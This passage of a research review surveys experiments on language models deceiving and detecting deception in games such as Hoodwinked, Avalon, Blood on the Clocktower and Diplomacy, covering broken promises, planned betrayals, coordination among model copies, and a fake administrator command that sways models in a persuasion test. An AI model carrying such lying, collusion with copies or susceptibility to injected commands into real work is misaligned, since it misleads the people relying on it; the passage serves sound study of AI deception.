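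The newer models were also better at playing innocents. Groups played by Ada or Curie banished the killer in 30% to 34% of games on average, compared with 53% to 57% for groups played by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. So the table is evidence that models improved in both roles. The section "How deception and detection change with model size" covers later research on size, including a 2025 paper, *Among Us*, which found frontier models relatively better at producing deception than at detecting it.

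### Persuasion or more careful killing

A killer can escape a vote by persuading the others or by leaving them little evidence. O'Gara credits persuasion, because the more advanced killers were not much more careful. About 20% of their murders had an eyewitness, compared with 21% for the less advanced killers, and they committed almost the same number of murders per game (1.40 and 1.38). However, they waited longer before their first murder in 75% of the comparisons.

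The votes also fit this explanation. If better killers succeeded because of what they said, their advantage should be larger among players who had to rely on the discussion. Non-witnesses were less likely to vote for the more advanced killer in 19 of the 24 comparisons (79%). Eyewitnesses, who should be harder to fool, were less likely to vote for that killer in only 55%.

But a killer's speech can help it without being a skilful lie. Ada and Curie often wrote poorly by later standards, and a confused statement among fluent ones may attract votes whatever its content. If discussion produced the advantage, the advantage should disappear when the same crossed games are played in silence. O'Gara reports silent games only for GPT-3.5 and Curie, each playing against itself.

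Banishment is also an imperfect measure of the killer's success. The killer's goal is to murder everyone before they escape, and in 79% of the comparisons, more innocent players escaped when the killer was the more advanced model. Players who escape can no longer vote to banish the killer. Some of the low banishment rates may therefore be due to killers murdering too slowly, although that alone would not explain why the remaining non-witnesses voted for other players.

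With 50 or 100 games per cell, a difference of ten points between two cells can easily be due to chance. The short statements also restrict both sides. A killer has no room for a detailed alibi, and a witness who speaks first cannot answer the killer's denial. Costa and Vicente's Mafia game gives players a second round in which to reply, but they can still vote out the wrong player. In one sample game from the paper, a villager calls the mafioso defensive and says she is leaning towards believing the detective, then votes the detective out.

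### Murder mysteries with scripts

In Hoodwinked, players have almost nothing to discuss except who was in which room. In a scripted murder mystery, such as the Chinese game jubensha, each player receives a character's life story, including a timeline of the day of the crime and often a secret. Each script holds a different part of the story, so the group has more to gain from discussion than it does in Hoodwinked.

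Wu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Deciphering Digital Detectives*, had copies of GPT-3.5 play four such mysteries, each with four or five characters. The players introduce themselves, account for their movements and question each other, then receive clue cards and ask more questions before an anonymous vote. The civilians win if the murderer gets the most votes. The murderer may lie but civilians must answer honestly, so if two accounts conflict, one of the speakers must be the murderer, unless a civilian has made a mistake.

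Wu and colleagues measured how much players learned from the conversation by asking them factual questions about other players' scripts, such as when two characters met. Players with no memory of the conversation correctly answered 30% of questions about other civilians and 32% of questions about the murderer. Players with the full version of the software correctly answered 50% and 51%. So the other players came to know the murderer's story about as well as anyone else's. But many of these questions concern harmless details, so a murderer could answer them truthfully and still hide the crime.

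The software may have made the murderer more forthcoming. It adds relevant facts that a player's draft answer left out, then compares the answer with the player's script and requests another attempt if too few of the facts are true. Wu and colleagues describe no exception for the murderer. In the version with all these steps, civilians won most often and the murderer received the largest share of votes. This agrees with O'Gara's finding that discussion helps the group, but the game is a poor test of deception when the murderer is under pressure to give detailed and accurate answers.

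If civilians win more often with a new method of questioning, the method may have helped them or made the murderer play worse. To separate these effects, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Questioning the Unknown*, changed how civilians chose their questions but kept the murderer's method the same. They also instructed the murderer to pretend to be innocent, and used GPT-3.5 to generate everybody's conversation.

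Even this simple murderer was hard to convict. On most of the 12 scripts, civilians using Wu and colleagues' method did not vote out a murderer in any of three runs. Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 answer questions about each case after reading every character's script, without having to question anyone. It usually did better than the players, but its limited ability to deduce still held it back. The murderers' survival is therefore weak evidence that they lied well.

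### Culprits who confess

As part of a larger experiment with eight murder-mystery scripts, *MIRAGE* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) had culprits confess before the vote, so that any who survived could not have done so through successful denial. In the main experiment, five models each played every script once, apparently as all the characters. A single run with GPT-4 cost about 600 to 700 dollars, which limited the number of runs.

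The published victory score depends on the culprit's place in the final vote. It is 100 for first place, 50 for second, 33 for third, and so on, averaged over the eight scripts. Qwen-2-7B, a small open model, scored 52, GPT-4o 47, GPT-4 35, GLM-4-9B 32 and GPT-3.5 29. Given the number of characters in each script, and assuming one culprit per script, ranking the characters at random would score about 43, with a standard error of about ten. None of the five models did clearly better than that. The scores cannot show whether the culprits lied well, because a group that ignored the discussion would get much the same result.

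In the confession test, Qwen-2-7B played the culprit and four other small models played the civilians. Cai and colleagues ran the scripts once normally and once with the culprit forced to confess. If the civilians had voted for the character who confessed, they would have scored 100.

| Civilians' model | Victory score, normal game | Victory score, culprit confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1-7B | 38.7 | 24.5 |
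| Qwen-1.5-7B | 49.7 | 45.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 39.0 | 23.8 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 31.3 | 50.0 |

Three of the four groups did worse after the confession, and the fourth still fell far short of 100. The differences between the columns may be noise, but the low scores in the second column show that these models often failed to vote for the killer even after a confession, so a denial would hardly have needed to be convincing.

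Cai and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from trust scores, which changed by less than four points after the confession. This is weaker evidence than the votes, because the score may be an average over all the characters, as it is in the main results. A collapse of trust in one culprit could then lower it by only a few points. They also say that Yi-1.5-9B did better because it alone became more suspicious of confessed criminals. But its trust score rose from 55.7 to 57.6, and by their formula a higher score means more trust.

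### How hard the mysteries are without lies

In the board game Clue, players use cards to work out the murderer, weapon and room. The murderer is one of the cards, so no player has a crime to hide. In *How Clued up are LLMs?*, Ansell and Toney had six players drawn from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash play a text version. Only four of the 18 games ended in a correct win, and training on logic puzzles did not reliably help. If models struggle to combine evidence when no player is secretly the murderer, some of their failures in games with a liar must have the same cause.

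In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games*, Zhong, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested and trained models as listeners. They used *WhodunitBench*, a collection of 50 murder-mystery scripts, and gave models the characters' backgrounds, text and picture clues, and the dialogue so far. GPT-4V named the murderer correctly in 24.2% of cases, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that also reads pictures, in 25.6%. If the *WhodunitBench* scripts have about as many players as those in Wu and colleagues' much larger collection, which average between six and seven, guessing at random among the other characters would succeed about 18% of the time.

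Zhong and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a mixture of human-written and synthetic mysteries. They first trained it to imitate worked examples, then used reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers and for playing its character well. One of the rewards was higher for questioning the murderer than for questioning anyone else.

Accuracy at naming the murderer rose to 36.9%. Nearly all of the gain came from the second stage, since the model reached 35.5% without the first stage but only 26.1% without the second. Its score for how naturally and coherently it played a character fell slightly, from 7.1 to 6.8 out of ten. That score does not show whether the model became better or worse at lying. A test of that would have the trained model play the murderer and leave the listeners unchanged.

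## Teams with secret members in Avalon and Blood on the Clocktower

Unlike Hoodwinked and the murder mysteries, where the killer lies alone, Avalon and Blood on the Clocktower have several deceivers who know each other from the start. They can vote together and vouch for each other, and they know which players are honest, while most honest players have to suspect everyone. But the deceivers' stories have to agree, and when the group exposes one of them, anyone who defended that player looks guilty too. A deceiver may therefore do better by abandoning a teammate. *Avalon's Game of Thoughts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Morgana, an evil player who proposes a mission team without her ally so that the good players will trust her.

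### Merlin and the Assassin

Five-player Avalon has two evil players and three good ones. For each mission, a leader proposes a team of two or three, and the players discuss it and vote on whether to send it. The members of an approved team then secretly choose success or failure. Good players must choose success, and the mission fails if any member chooses failure. Afterwards everyone learns how many members chose failure, but not which ones. Evil wins once three of the five missions have failed.

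In Avalon, one good player, Merlin, knows who the evil players are. If the good team completes three missions, an evil player called the Assassin gets one guess at who Merlin is, and a correct guess wins the game for evil. So Merlin can't simply announce who is evil, as a seer might in Werewolf, and has to guide the other good players without seeming to know more than they do.

*AvalonBench* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes a Merlin who fails to hide what he knows. After a three-player mission with one sabotage, he argues that both of the other members are evil. The sabotage shows only that at least one of them is, so an ordinary good player would have no grounds to accuse both, and the Assassin correctly picks him as Merlin. Ordinary good players can protect Merlin by pretending to have secret knowledge, so they also have a reason to mislead others.

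Suppose that good completes three missions with probability *q*, and that the Assassin then finds Merlin with probability *m*. Good wins with probability

*q* × (1 − *m*).

Merlin's hints raise the good team's chance of completing three missions, but they also tend to raise the Assassin's chance of identifying Merlin. Light and colleagues ran 60 games with GPT-3.5 in every seat. The good team completed three missions in 31 games, but the Assassin identified Merlin in 21 of those, leaving the good team with ten wins (17%). An Assassin guessing at random among three good players would be right a third of the time. Against random guessing, the good team could have won as often by completing three missions in only 25% of games, so a Merlin who gave no useful hints might have done no worse.

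### Sabotage without a signal

Evil players cannot talk privately during Avalon's missions, so two on the same team cannot agree on which of them will sabotage it. One sabotage is enough to fail most missions, and a second can reveal who is evil. Two sabotages on a two-player team expose both evil players to the whole table, and on a three-player team they allow the one good member to identify both evil players.

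Two copies with the same instructions have to choose at the same moment whether to sabotage. If each sabotages independently with probability *p*, exactly one of them does so with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half. A convention does better, such as the one in Light and colleagues' simple rule-based players, where the ordinary evil player holds back whenever the Assassin is on the same mission. Because they share weights, copies of one model might settle on the same convention without discussing it, but they might equally make the same mistake.

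An experiment by He and colleagues shows how much such a mistake can hurt the evil team. GPT-5-mini played every seat in The Resistance, the game Avalon is based on, which has evil players called spies but no Merlin or Assassin. In one version, the spies received a strategy guide that GPT-5-mini had written from the rules alone and revised twice without playing. The guide told a spy to sabotage every mission that included both spies. Spies with the guide won 2% of 60 games, compared with 33% for spies without it. The guide contained other advice, so this instruction may not account for the whole drop.

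### Which side wins

Avalon's rules favour evil even when nobody plays well. In He and colleagues' version of The Resistance, the two sides win about equally often if everyone moves at random. If Avalon's missions are equally balanced and the Assassin guesses at random among three good players, evil should win about 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 67% of games. Evil won 62% of 1,000 games with Light and colleagues' rule-based players, which is close to this estimate.

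The earliest results with copies on both sides come from models that developers have since replaced. In AvalonBench, GPT-3.5's evil players won 83% of games, which is above chance. Some won despite announcing their plans. In one transcript, the Assassin recommends a teammate for her dedication to evil, although that player is good. *InterIntent* (Liu, Anand and colleagues, 2024) ran 40 five-player games with GPT-3.5 in every seat and five with GPT-4. Evil won 82% of the GPT-3.5 games and three of the five GPT-4 games.

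Liu and colleagues also report how often good leaders proposed a team with no evil players. GPT-3.5's good leaders did so 32% of the time. With the usual team sizes, a leader who includes itself and picks the others at random would do so about 30% of the time. So GPT-3.5's good side lost mainly because it could not tell who was evil, and its evil side needed little skill to win. GPT-4's good leaders proposed all-good teams 71% of the time, but that figure comes from very few missions.

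Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, had GPT-5.1 play 188 games of Avalon against itself. In 120 of them, the number of players varied from five to ten, and players could remember earlier games in half of the 120. The table compares these with the older games. Its counts of how often the Assassin found Merlin are calculated from the published percentages.

| Study | Model in every seat | Games | Evil wins | Merlin found | Expected from random guessing |
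|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 60 | 83% | 21 of 31 | about 10 |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 40 | 82% | 5 of 12 | 4 |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4 | 5 | 60% | 1 of 3 | 1 |
| Ellawela, with memory | GPT-5.1 | 60 | 67% | 5 of 25 | about 6 |
| Ellawela, without memory | GPT-5.1 | 60 | 80% | not reported | – |

Evil won more games than good in every set in the table, but its win rate is clearly above the chance level for five players only in the large GPT-3.5 samples. In Ellawela's five-player games, evil won six of ten games with memory and six of ten without. Memory appears to help the good team in larger groups, though the overall difference in win rate, 13 percentage points, is only about 1.7 times its standard error.

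*Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) reports a similar imbalance against a more recent model, GPT-5.4. A trained version of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, won 27% of its games on the good side and 64% on the evil side. The paper attributes this to good players having to infer roles from sparse evidence while evil players start fully coordinated. Merlin and ordinary good players always win or lose together, but the paper gives different win rates for them, so the trained model probably filled only one seat per game. If so, each table mixed the two models, and the results depend heavily on how GPT-5.4 played the other seats.

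The Resistance shows more clearly how well the models play, because its missions are balanced and no Assassin can overturn their outcome. He et al. had ten models each play 60 games in which every player was a copy of the same model. The spies' win rate ranged from 15% for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, to 100% for Qwen2.5-3B. Spies won 93% of games with Gemma3-27B, 67% with GPT-4o and 33% with GPT-5-mini.

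Qwen2.5-3B's spies won every all-same game, where all players were copies of the model, but they were only average in crossed games against other models. Its resistance side was the worst of the ten. GPT-5-mini also had average spies, but its resistance side was the best. For both models, the all-same win rate reflects how well the model detects spies more than how well it lies.

When He and colleagues also replayed 270 crossed deals of The Resistance without discussion, the spies' win rate rose from 59% to 70%. Removing discussion from Werewolf raised the werewolves' win rate more, from 56% to 73%. This makes sense, because players of The Resistance can still learn from team proposals, votes and mission results, while Werewolf's villagers lose their seer's findings. To test whether discussion helped the villagers merely by making players think before voting, He and colleagues also replaced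 each speech in Werewolf with private reasoning. The werewolves still won 69% of games, so most of the benefit of discussion came from what the other players said.

### How Merlin gives himself away

An Assassin may find Merlin because Merlin reveals too much or because the Assassin reads other players well. In a test by Light and colleagues, GPT-3.5 played the Assassin, and rule-based programs made every other player's decisions. In games with discussion, GPT-3.5 also wrote those players' speeches. The Assassin found Merlin in 67% of attempts with discussion and 8% without. Since the programs followed the same rules in both conditions, the speeches must have revealed who Merlin was.

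Light and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 reveals identities quickly when it talks. Wang and colleagues give a clear example, in which Merlin objects to a team by saying that he is Merlin and knows it includes an evil player. An Assassin needs no skill at detection to find a Merlin who says this. A better test of the Assassin would have several models read the same speeches.

Wang and colleagues tried to fix the problem with a prompting method. A player first guesses the others' roles in private and drafts a speech, then imagines how players in each role would react and revises the draft. ChatGPT and Claude both won more often as good players when they used the method against evil players who used ordinary step-by-step reasoning. ChatGPT also won more often as the evil side when it used the method against good players who also used it.

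GPT-4 also compared good players' speeches from 20 ChatGPT games and judged the revised speeches better at concealment. Its judgment is weaker evidence than an Assassin's guesses during a game. Liu and colleagues adapted Wang and colleagues' prompts for their own GPT-3.5 games, where the Assassin found Merlin in 5 of 12 attempts, compared with 21 of 31 in AvalonBench. A lower rate is what better concealment would produce, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

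GPT-5.1's Merlins hid well in the games with memory, where the Assassin did no better than guessing, but Ellawela had set the model to reason only briefly in those games. Ellawela varied this setting in a separate set of 18 five-player games. At medium and high effort, the evil team found Merlin in all but one of its seven or eight attempts, where guessing would succeed about a third of the time. All the players in a game had the same setting, so Merlin also had longer to plan what to say. The extra reasoning seems to have helped the evil team find Merlin more than it helped Merlin hide, although there were too few attempts to be sure.

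Liu and colleagues tested more directly whether a model can work out another player's intentions, such as defending a teammate or casting suspicion on an innocent player, from what that player says. GPT-4 scored 46.9 out of 100 on speeches by GPT-4 and 45.7 on speeches by GPT-3.5, so it had almost no advantage with its own copies. GPT-3.5 scored 31.7 on its own speeches and 24.9 on GPT-4's, but GPT-4's speeches were also longer and harder to follow. People scored above 60 on both models' speeches.

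### Waiting before the sabotage

An evil player who sabotages the first mission makes both members of a two-player team suspects. Letting the mission succeed gives the good side one of the three successes it needs to win, but can earn the evil player a place on later teams. Ellawela found evil players waiting in this way in 9 of 12 games at medium or high reasoning effort and in 27 of 76 at low effort, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Ellawela calls this more sophisticated deception, but does not report whether players who waited won more often.

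*LLM-Based Agent Society Investigation* (2023) tested planning more directly by removing parts of the software that guided evil players. Each version played ten games against simpler agents. Evil won two fewer games without its planning step, and one fewer when it analysed only its teammates. A difference of one game cannot support the paper's conclusion that analysing opponents is paramount for evil.

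Ellawela also had the same five copies of GPT-5.1, at low effort, play 50 games in a row. After every game they learned each other's roles and wrote notes for the next one. The two players with the best reputations after 20 games appeared on 46% more approved mission teams in the remaining games than the two with the worst. All five had the same weights, so their reputations must have differed because of things like the roles they happened to get, their names, and chance variation in what they said.

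In their notes, the players described one another differently depending on role. They called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was good, and never after games in which he was evil. Ellawela takes this as a sign that the players formed a view of how each of them behaves in each role. But they wrote the notes after learning who was evil, so a player may have called Bob straightforward just because it knew he had been honest. The notes are not evidence that anyone could spot Bob's lies during a game.

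### Clocktower with Claude in every seat

Blood on the Clocktower is a more elaborate relative of Werewolf. Each night a Demon, helped by evil minions, kills a player, and each day the good players try to execute the Demon. Each player has a character with its own power or drawback, and some powers give good players false information. Players can send private messages, so the evil team can plan together during the game.

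One programmer had Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, models from 2024 and 2025, play a few dozen games of Blood on the Clocktower, with the same model in every seat of a game. The findings that follow are impressions from reading the games, not counts. The evil teams coordinated very little. The Demon learns three good characters that no player holds, so evil players can safely claim them, but the Demons did not tell their minions which characters these were. Spies, who know every player's character, did not tell the Demon which good players were most dangerous.

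When the programmer added advice to share this kind of information, evil players shared the safe characters, which the advice specifically suggested, but Spies still kept what they knew to themselves. Without such advice, only the evil players run by Claude 3.5 Haiku, the weakest of the three models, contacted each other, and their messages had little substance. The programmer suspected that Anthropic had not trained Claude to work with other agents. The games can't confirm this, but they show that players who know their teammates don't automatically form a joint plan, even when those teammates are copies.

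Good players were sometimes too quick to agree. In one game, Emily, whose power had proved she was good, argued that a real Investigator always gets true information about her character, even when an evil player has poisoned the Investigator. The game has no such rule. Three other good players repeated the claim almost word for word to justify voting against Susan, and they did not question it in their private reasoning. Susan was the Demon, so the invented rule helped the good team win.

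In another game, a Demon lied about a rule to discredit an accusation. Nobody believed her, but one player rejected her argument for an irrelevant reason, which several others then repeated, including the Demon's minion. The minion noted privately that she needed to distance herself from a teammate who was playing badly.

Like the villagers who repeated their seer's speech, these players had read the words they echoed. Games with the same script and a different model in each seat would help show whether shared weights made them quicker to agree. (The section "Whether copies see through each other better than other models do" covers what shared errors do to a vote.)

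### A planned sacrifice

In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) reports much better teamwork from newer models. The benchmark is the work of one podcaster, who spent about $20,000 on 386 games of Clocktower. Its ranking comes from games between different models, so the evil players could plan with copies of their own model but had to fool a different one.

In one game, GPT-6 Astra played evil and Claude Opus 5.5 played good. The evil team's plan worked as follows:

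1. Harper, the Demon, claimed to be the Investigator, a good character who receives information about which players might be evil.
2. Alex, a minion with the character of Baron, privately suggested that Harper accuse him. His power did not depend on his staying alive, so his death would cost the team little. He also pointed out that a good player with the character of Undertaker might then confirm that he was the Baron.
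3. Harper accused Alex, and the good players executed him.
4. The Undertaker learned that Alex had been the Baron and told everyone, adding that Harper's information must have been real.
5. Harper became the most trusted player at the table and survived until evil won.

The Undertaker's report was true, but it was a mistake to treat it as proof that Harper was honest, because a Demon also knows who the minions are. Suppose a real Investigator's accusation turns out right half the time, and good players think a Demon posing as one would accuse a minion only 10% of the time. Then a correct accusation multiplies the odds that Harper is honest by five. If Demons make this sacrifice half the time, the same report should not change the odds, so the plan works only against players who think it unlikely.

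In another game, Claude Opus 5.5 played the evil team and Claude Opus 4.6 played the good team. One good player was the Saint, whose execution makes evil win immediately. The village was about to execute the real Demon, and a minion realised that she would secretly take his place. She joined the accusers and proposed that if the game continued after the execution, the Saint must have been lying and should die next. The Saint agreed, and the condemned Demon used his last words to support the proposal. The minion had noted beforehand in her private reasoning that the village would have no way to know she had become the Demon, so this was clearly planned.

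Both plans go well beyond what the earlier Claude teams managed, but Patel picked these games because they were impressive, and the software was different. The games therefore show that newer models can make such plans, but not how often they do. It is also unclear how much it helped that the teammates were copies of one model. Alex's idea needed a teammate who would see its point at once, and a copy may be especially likely to do so. Games with evil teams of two different models would test this.

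Patel's ranking puts GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, from February. Elo ratings convert a difference in points into an expected win rate, here

1 / (1 + 10^(−430/400)) ≈ 92%.

This is a prediction from the ratings and may differ from the share of games that Astra won against Opus 4.6. Patel credits the improvement to better coordination, long-term coherence and strategic reasoning. A single rating can't separate the effects of these, or show whether Astra improved more at lying or at detecting lies. Other evidence on newer models is in "How deception and detection change with model size".

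### Good and evil win rates in mirrored games

Each match on Clocktower Radio, an online leaderboard, pairs two models in mirrored eight-player games of Blood on the Clocktower, so that each model plays both good and evil. Good won 60% of the 1,322 games in a snapshot without GPT-6 Astra. Evil's advantage in Avalon therefore doesn't extend to every game in which the deceivers know each other. The outcome also depends on each game's rules, including the powers they give the good players.

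| Model | Wins as good | Wins as evil | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 76% | 74% | 34 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 88% | 58% | 26 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium reasoning) | 76% | 63% | 82 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68% | 42% | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 23% | 52 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% | 37% | 30 |

Kimi K2.6 had the best record as evil and MiMo-V2.5-Pro the best as good, but these leads are uncertain because there were so few matches. DeepSeek V3.2 is the only model with a much better record as evil than as good. Its evil record is still below the average of 40%, so the gap comes from playing poorly as good rather than lying well.

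The ten highest-rated entries on the leaderboard have average win rates of 76% as good and 55% as evil, compared with 39% and 28% for the ten lowest. The difference is larger on the good side, which counts against the idea that better models improve mainly at deception. But a good team in Clocktower also has to pool its information and work out which of it is false, so a higher win rate as good may reflect better deduction as much as better lie detection.

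## Promises and betrayal in Diplomacy and So Long Sucker

Diplomacy and So Long Sucker have no hidden identities, unlike Werewolf, Avalon and Clocktower, but players still hide what they mean to do. The typical lie is a promise the speaker does not intend to keep. Researchers can compare a promise with the speaker's later moves, so they depend less on players' own labels than Agarwal and colleagues did in *WOLF*.

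### Broken promises and changes of plan

Diplomacy's map of Europe has 34 supply centres, and the first of the seven players to capture 18 of them wins. Each turn, the players negotiate in private and then reveal all their orders simultaneously. Units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province needs support from another unit, often an ally's. Players therefore must commit their units before they see whether an ally has kept its word.

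*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) gives an example in which England has a fleet in Norway and offers to support a German fleet into Sweden. Germany agrees. Germany keeps its promise if its fleet then moves to Sweden, and betrays England if the fleet attacks Norway instead. If the fleet goes to Denmark because Germany has started to worry about an attack by France, Germany has not done what it said it would, but it may have meant to when it agreed.

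Wongkamjan and colleagues count a commitment as broken whenever the promised move is missing from the final orders, so both Norway and Denmark count. They argue that Denmark should be included because England may have acted on a belief that Germany failed to correct. To tell whether Germany lied, however, a researcher needs a record of what it was planning when it made the promise. Germany lied if it was already planning to attack Norway, but not if it was planning to enter Sweden and later changed its mind.

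*When Agents Lie* (2026) had three models play simpler games in which each player wrote a private plan, announced a move and then acted. In the conditions with the most deception, over 90% of the moves that departed from an announcement were already in the private plan, so these were mostly lies rather than changes of mind. The share varied with the conditions, and it may well be lower in Diplomacy, where several rounds of negotiation can come between a promise and the orders.

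### Cicero's promises to people and to its copies

Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, was the first program to play Diplomacy with full negotiation at a human level. In an online league it scored more than twice the average of its human opponents. A planning program chose Cicero's moves, and a language model wrote messages to fit them. Meta's researchers said they had trained Cicero to be "largely honest and helpful".

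*AI Deception* (2023) disputes this description with transcripts of Cicero's games against people. In some, Cicero made a commitment that, according to the paper, it never intended to keep. In others, it attacked an ally once the alliance no longer helped it win. Writing messages that fit the current plan does not prevent this second kind of betrayal, because the planner can choose different moves later. The transcripts are a handful of selected examples, so they show that Cicero could deceive but not how often it did.

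Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games of Diplomacy in which two to four people played and copies of Cicero took the remaining seats, so nearly half of all messages went from one copy to another. A program extracted the promised and suggested moves from the messages and compared them with the orders players submitted. The researchers also recorded what each player planned before negotiating, and counted a suggestion as persuasive if the receiver followed it without having already planned to.

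| Sender | Receiver | Messages | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | Cicero | 13,319 | 77 (0.6%) | 7.0% |
| Cicero | Human | 6,960 | 53 (0.8%) | 10.9% |
| Human | Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 8.6% |
| Human | Human | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 21.1% |

Cicero broke slightly fewer commitments to its copies than to people, but the difference is only about 1.5 times its standard error. The program that flagged broken commitments was also unreliable. In a check of about 4,800 messages, only 51% of those it flagged contained a broken commitment, and it missed 29% of the real ones. The figures are therefore no evidence that Cicero treated its copies differently.

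Cicero persuaded its copies less often than it persuaded people. But people persuaded Cicero only slightly more often than its copies did, so it was probably hard to persuade, whoever was speaking. Copies may also have had fewer chances to persuade each other because they used the same planner. If one copy suggested a move that the other had already planned, the suggestion could not count as persuasion.

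The human players marked which of their own messages were lies and which incoming messages they thought were lies. They suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages and 7.1% of each other's, although Cicero broke fewer commitments. People sent each other 45 deliberate lies, and the recipients recognised five. They had marked 162 messages as lies, and the same number of marks placed at random would have caught about three. Cicero did not label the messages it received, so we can't compare this with how often one copy of Cicero recognised another's lies.

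Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games with Cicero in all seven seats to test whether it needed to talk to win. In each game, three copies could send messages and four played in silence. The three talkers used ordinary language in 60 games, sent only messages about moves in another 60, and sent random messages from old games in the other 60. Talkers restricted to messages about moves did best, but they gained only 0.2 more supply centres than those sending random messages, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. The experiment did not measure deception, but if sensible messages helped these copies so little, lies probably didn't help them much either.

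### Judging a promise before the orders

A listener can also ask who would profit if a promise turned out to be false. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, built a lie detector on this idea, using the part of Cicero that estimates how well each player will do after a given set of orders. For Germany's promise to enter Sweden with English support, it would calculate three quantities:

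- Bait is how much England gains by giving the support instead of following its own plan, if Germany keeps its word.
- Switch is how much England loses if it gives the support and Germany attacks Norway.
- Edge is how much better Germany's attack turns out because England followed the proposal.

A small neural network combines these numbers with the wording of the message. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested it on 1,000 messages from games between people, 80 of them lies. About 95% of the messages it flagged were lies, though this figure does not measure how many lies it missed. Llama 3.1 8B judged the messages directly and flagged nearly half of them.

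The same method might work especially well between copies of Cicero, because the listener could value a betrayal exactly as the speaker's planner does. With a human speaker, the listener has to assume that the person evaluates the board in a similar way. The experiment used only human lies, so it did not test the method between copies.

### GPT-4 in all seven seats

In *Welfare Diplomacy*, Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) had one language model play all seven powers under rules that reward disarmament. Each year, a player scores a point for every supply centre it holds beyond its number of military units. The game ends after a fixed number of years, with no single winner. GPT-4 was the most successful of the six models they tested, and most of its copies disarmed together.

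Mukobi and colleagues counted the supply centres that players took from each other, as a rough sign of behaviour that undermines cooperation. They did not count lies. Copies took far fewer centres in Welfare Diplomacy than in ordinary Diplomacy, so the peace between them was largely due to the scoring. That peace is therefore little evidence of whether the copies would keep promises when they could gain by breaking them.

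The GPT-4 copies also seemed unable to recognise a betrayal. In a further test, one player behaved like the other copies for up to three years, or until the others had no more than ten units between them. Then a program trained for conquest took over its moves. Even one such player profited at the others' expense. Mukobi and colleagues describe the remaining copies as "extremely dovish and credulous", because they went on ascribing peaceful motives to the attacker long after the attacks began. This description is the researchers' impression from reading the games, and they ran each version of the test only once.

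### Promises by newer models

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models under the ordinary rules. In its main set-up, the tested model always played France, and six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model, played the other powers. These games were therefore among copies of one model only when the tested model was Devstral-Small itself.

Duffy and colleagues measured deception in four models, with eight games each. One instance of GPT-4o picked out France's promises, and another checked whether France's next orders fulfilled them. The table gives the percentage of promises each model broke.

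| Model playing France | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To attack together | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that models break the promises that would most limit their freedom, but promises to attack or give support are also the hardest to carry out. The models in the benchmark often gave invalid orders, with error rates of 6% to 14%, and had particular trouble with support orders. A model that promised support and then wrote an invalid order would count as having betrayed its ally. Each player kept a private diary, so comparing promises with diary entries from the same turn could show whether a broken promise was a lie or a mistake.

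Kimi-K2 broke 51% of its promises overall, the highest rate, and Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35%, the lowest. They differed partly because nearly half of Kimi-K2's promises were to attack together, a kind of promise that every model often broke. If Kimi-K2 and Mistral-Small had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, each would have broken about 48%. These percentages are not comparable with Cicero's, which are shares of all messages.

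Duffy and colleagues ran a test of persuasion, which was the closest they came to measuring how often the other powers foresaw a broken promise. Several models took turns as Turkey and used a prescribed method to try to improve relations with six copies of Mistral-Small, all of which regarded Turkey as an enemy. Lying worked in 11% of attempts, and appeals to reason, empathy or fairness worked less often. A fake administrator's command to obey Turkey worked in 31%. A lie's failure does not show that the listener detected it, since a listener can believe a message and still see no reason to change sides.

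*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) compares the negotiating styles of people and models, using positions from human games. The eight tactics it labels include apologies, compliments and reasoning about moves, but not deception. In the human games, all eight were correlated with gaining supply centres, although players in a strong position may attract more negotiation.

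### The alliance bank

So Long Sucker is a four-player game that John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950. Players take turns placing coloured chips on piles, and a player captures a pile by matching the colour of its top chip. Anyone who runs out of chips must get some from another player or leave the game. The last player left wins, so players need allies but must eventually turn on them.

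The web page *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* reports the results of 162 games that a developer ran in January 2026 with four models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B. The four models played against each other in 146 games, and Gemini played every seat in the other 16.

The developer found 107 cases in which a player's private reasoning contradicted its public message. In one, Gemini planned to join Blue against Yellow and then betray Blue, while telling Yellow that they could both win by working together. This is good evidence of a lie, because Gemini already had the plan when it made the offer. The total is harder to interpret because the page does not include the method for identifying contradictions or a count for each model.

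GPT-OSS never used the optional field for private reasoning. The developer takes this as a sign that the model made promises without regard for whether they were true, though it may have planned without using the field.

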